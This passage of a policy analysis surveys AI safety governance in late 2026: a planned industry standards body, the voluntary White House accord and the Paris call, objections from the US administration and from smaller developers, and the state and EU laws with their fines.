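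On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an AI standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). By then the government's role was in doubt. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported on 24 September that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) adds that they had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

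In late September the Standards Authority for Frontier AI was still a plan, and its name was tentative. It would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Nobody had said how it would enforce its standards. Unless a law made membership compulsory, it could bind only the companies that chose to join.

Agreements to slow down would be even harder to enforce, because competition law may forbid them. Another article in Lawfare argues that a coordinated pause may be the most valuable safety measure the industry could take, and also the kind of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns. A statute ordering every company to pause would avoid this problem, since the companies would not be agreeing with each other.

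### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, five days after The Information's report, the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Brockman signed for OpenAI. Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) that the accord is voluntary and calls for internal controls, audits and board oversight.

The one-page text starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". In passages quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company promises to monitor what its models can do and to make sure they don't hack into other systems. An internal team and an independent auditor both assess this monitoring, and a committee of the company's board receives the reports and sees that any problems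 are fixed.

Each company chooses its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common auditor or testing method. Two companies could therefore pass very different audits, and a customer could not tell which was safer. The Standards Authority could help by certifying auditors, but a body founded by three of the six signatories would then be approving their auditors.

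Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord applies only to those who signed it. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos among those who attended the meeting but did not sign. It also reports that the companies can't be taken to court for breaking the accord, though Trump called it "morally binding".

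On 3 December officials met the six companies to set dates. According to CNA (2026), each company agreed to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for its internal controls by 31 December. It should have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim to" have its board committee meet by then. The White House announced no penalty for missing a deadline. Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor on time, but will find it much harder to check whether the auditor is any good.

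Anthropic had already gone further than the accord on outside checks. In September it promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they could inspect its training methods as well as its finished models. In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says they have started work. He now wants a law that would require such evaluators at every frontier developer and set speed limits on AI that improves itself. Anthropic accepted the evaluators before any law required it to, which is a modest sign of good faith, but it could also send them away without breaking any law.

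OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, along with eight other companies and six governments. The signatories promise to allow some independent testing and to shut systems down when something goes wrong. BetaKit reports that Google, Meta and the governments of the United States and China have not signed, and that it is unclear how anyone would enforce the promises.

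### Why others object

The Trump administration's main objection is that rules could cause the United States to lose its lead over China. In May 2026 Trump called off the signing of an executive order on reviewing frontier models, telling reporters that he didn't want to endanger that lead (Fortune, 2026). The draft had proposed a 90-day review period, while the order he signed in June allowed 30 days and left participation voluntary. PPC Land (2026) cites a consultant who attributed the delay to pressure from industry, including from Sacks. So some people in the industry opposed government review in the same weeks that others were asking for more of it.

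The objection about China is the same free-rider problem, but between countries. It is a serious argument against a long pause, but a much weaker one against incident reports or a few weeks of testing, which would hardly change who was ahead. Altman and Amodei both want other countries to join, but Chinese state media aren't receptive. Alberto quotes the *Global Times* describing Amodei's September essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI development.

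Some opponents also doubt the danger. Trump has dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes". Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said in September that predictions of AI destroying humanity were irresponsible and had no basis in science. Both men signed the accord two weeks later, which suggests that they object more to making safety checks compulsory than to the checks themselves.

Smaller developers are more worried about who writes the rules. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails, and Cohere has signed the Paris call. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei's plan to letting the makers of brand-name drugs design the approval process for generics.

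The usual way to spare small companies the burden of safety rules is to exempt them. Some recent laws and bills apply in full only to developers with revenue of at least $500 million a year. But according to Lawfare's article on Amodei's January essay, start-ups dispute whether such exemptions spare them the burden. For instance, a large customer might demand the same paperwork from a small supplier that the law requires from a big one.

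### The rules that bind companies now

AI companies that sign no voluntary commitments still have to obey several laws. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 and carries fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois will require audits from 2028. The EU's AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue.

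For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, a $1 million fine under California's SB 53 would be 0.002 percent of revenue, while the maximum European fine would be $1.5 billion. The California fine may be enough to make a company publish a safety plan, because publishing one costs little. It would not make a company delay an important model, but SB 53 doesn't require delays.

No federal statute yet requires a developer to have its models tested before release. MeriTalk reported that senators left for their pre-election break in October without advancing a comprehensive AI package. On 7 October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a proposed framework that would require independent audits before release, with a federal agency setting the standards. The three bills that would create a regulator able to block dangerous models were still pending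 in December, three months after OpenAI asked Congress to act.
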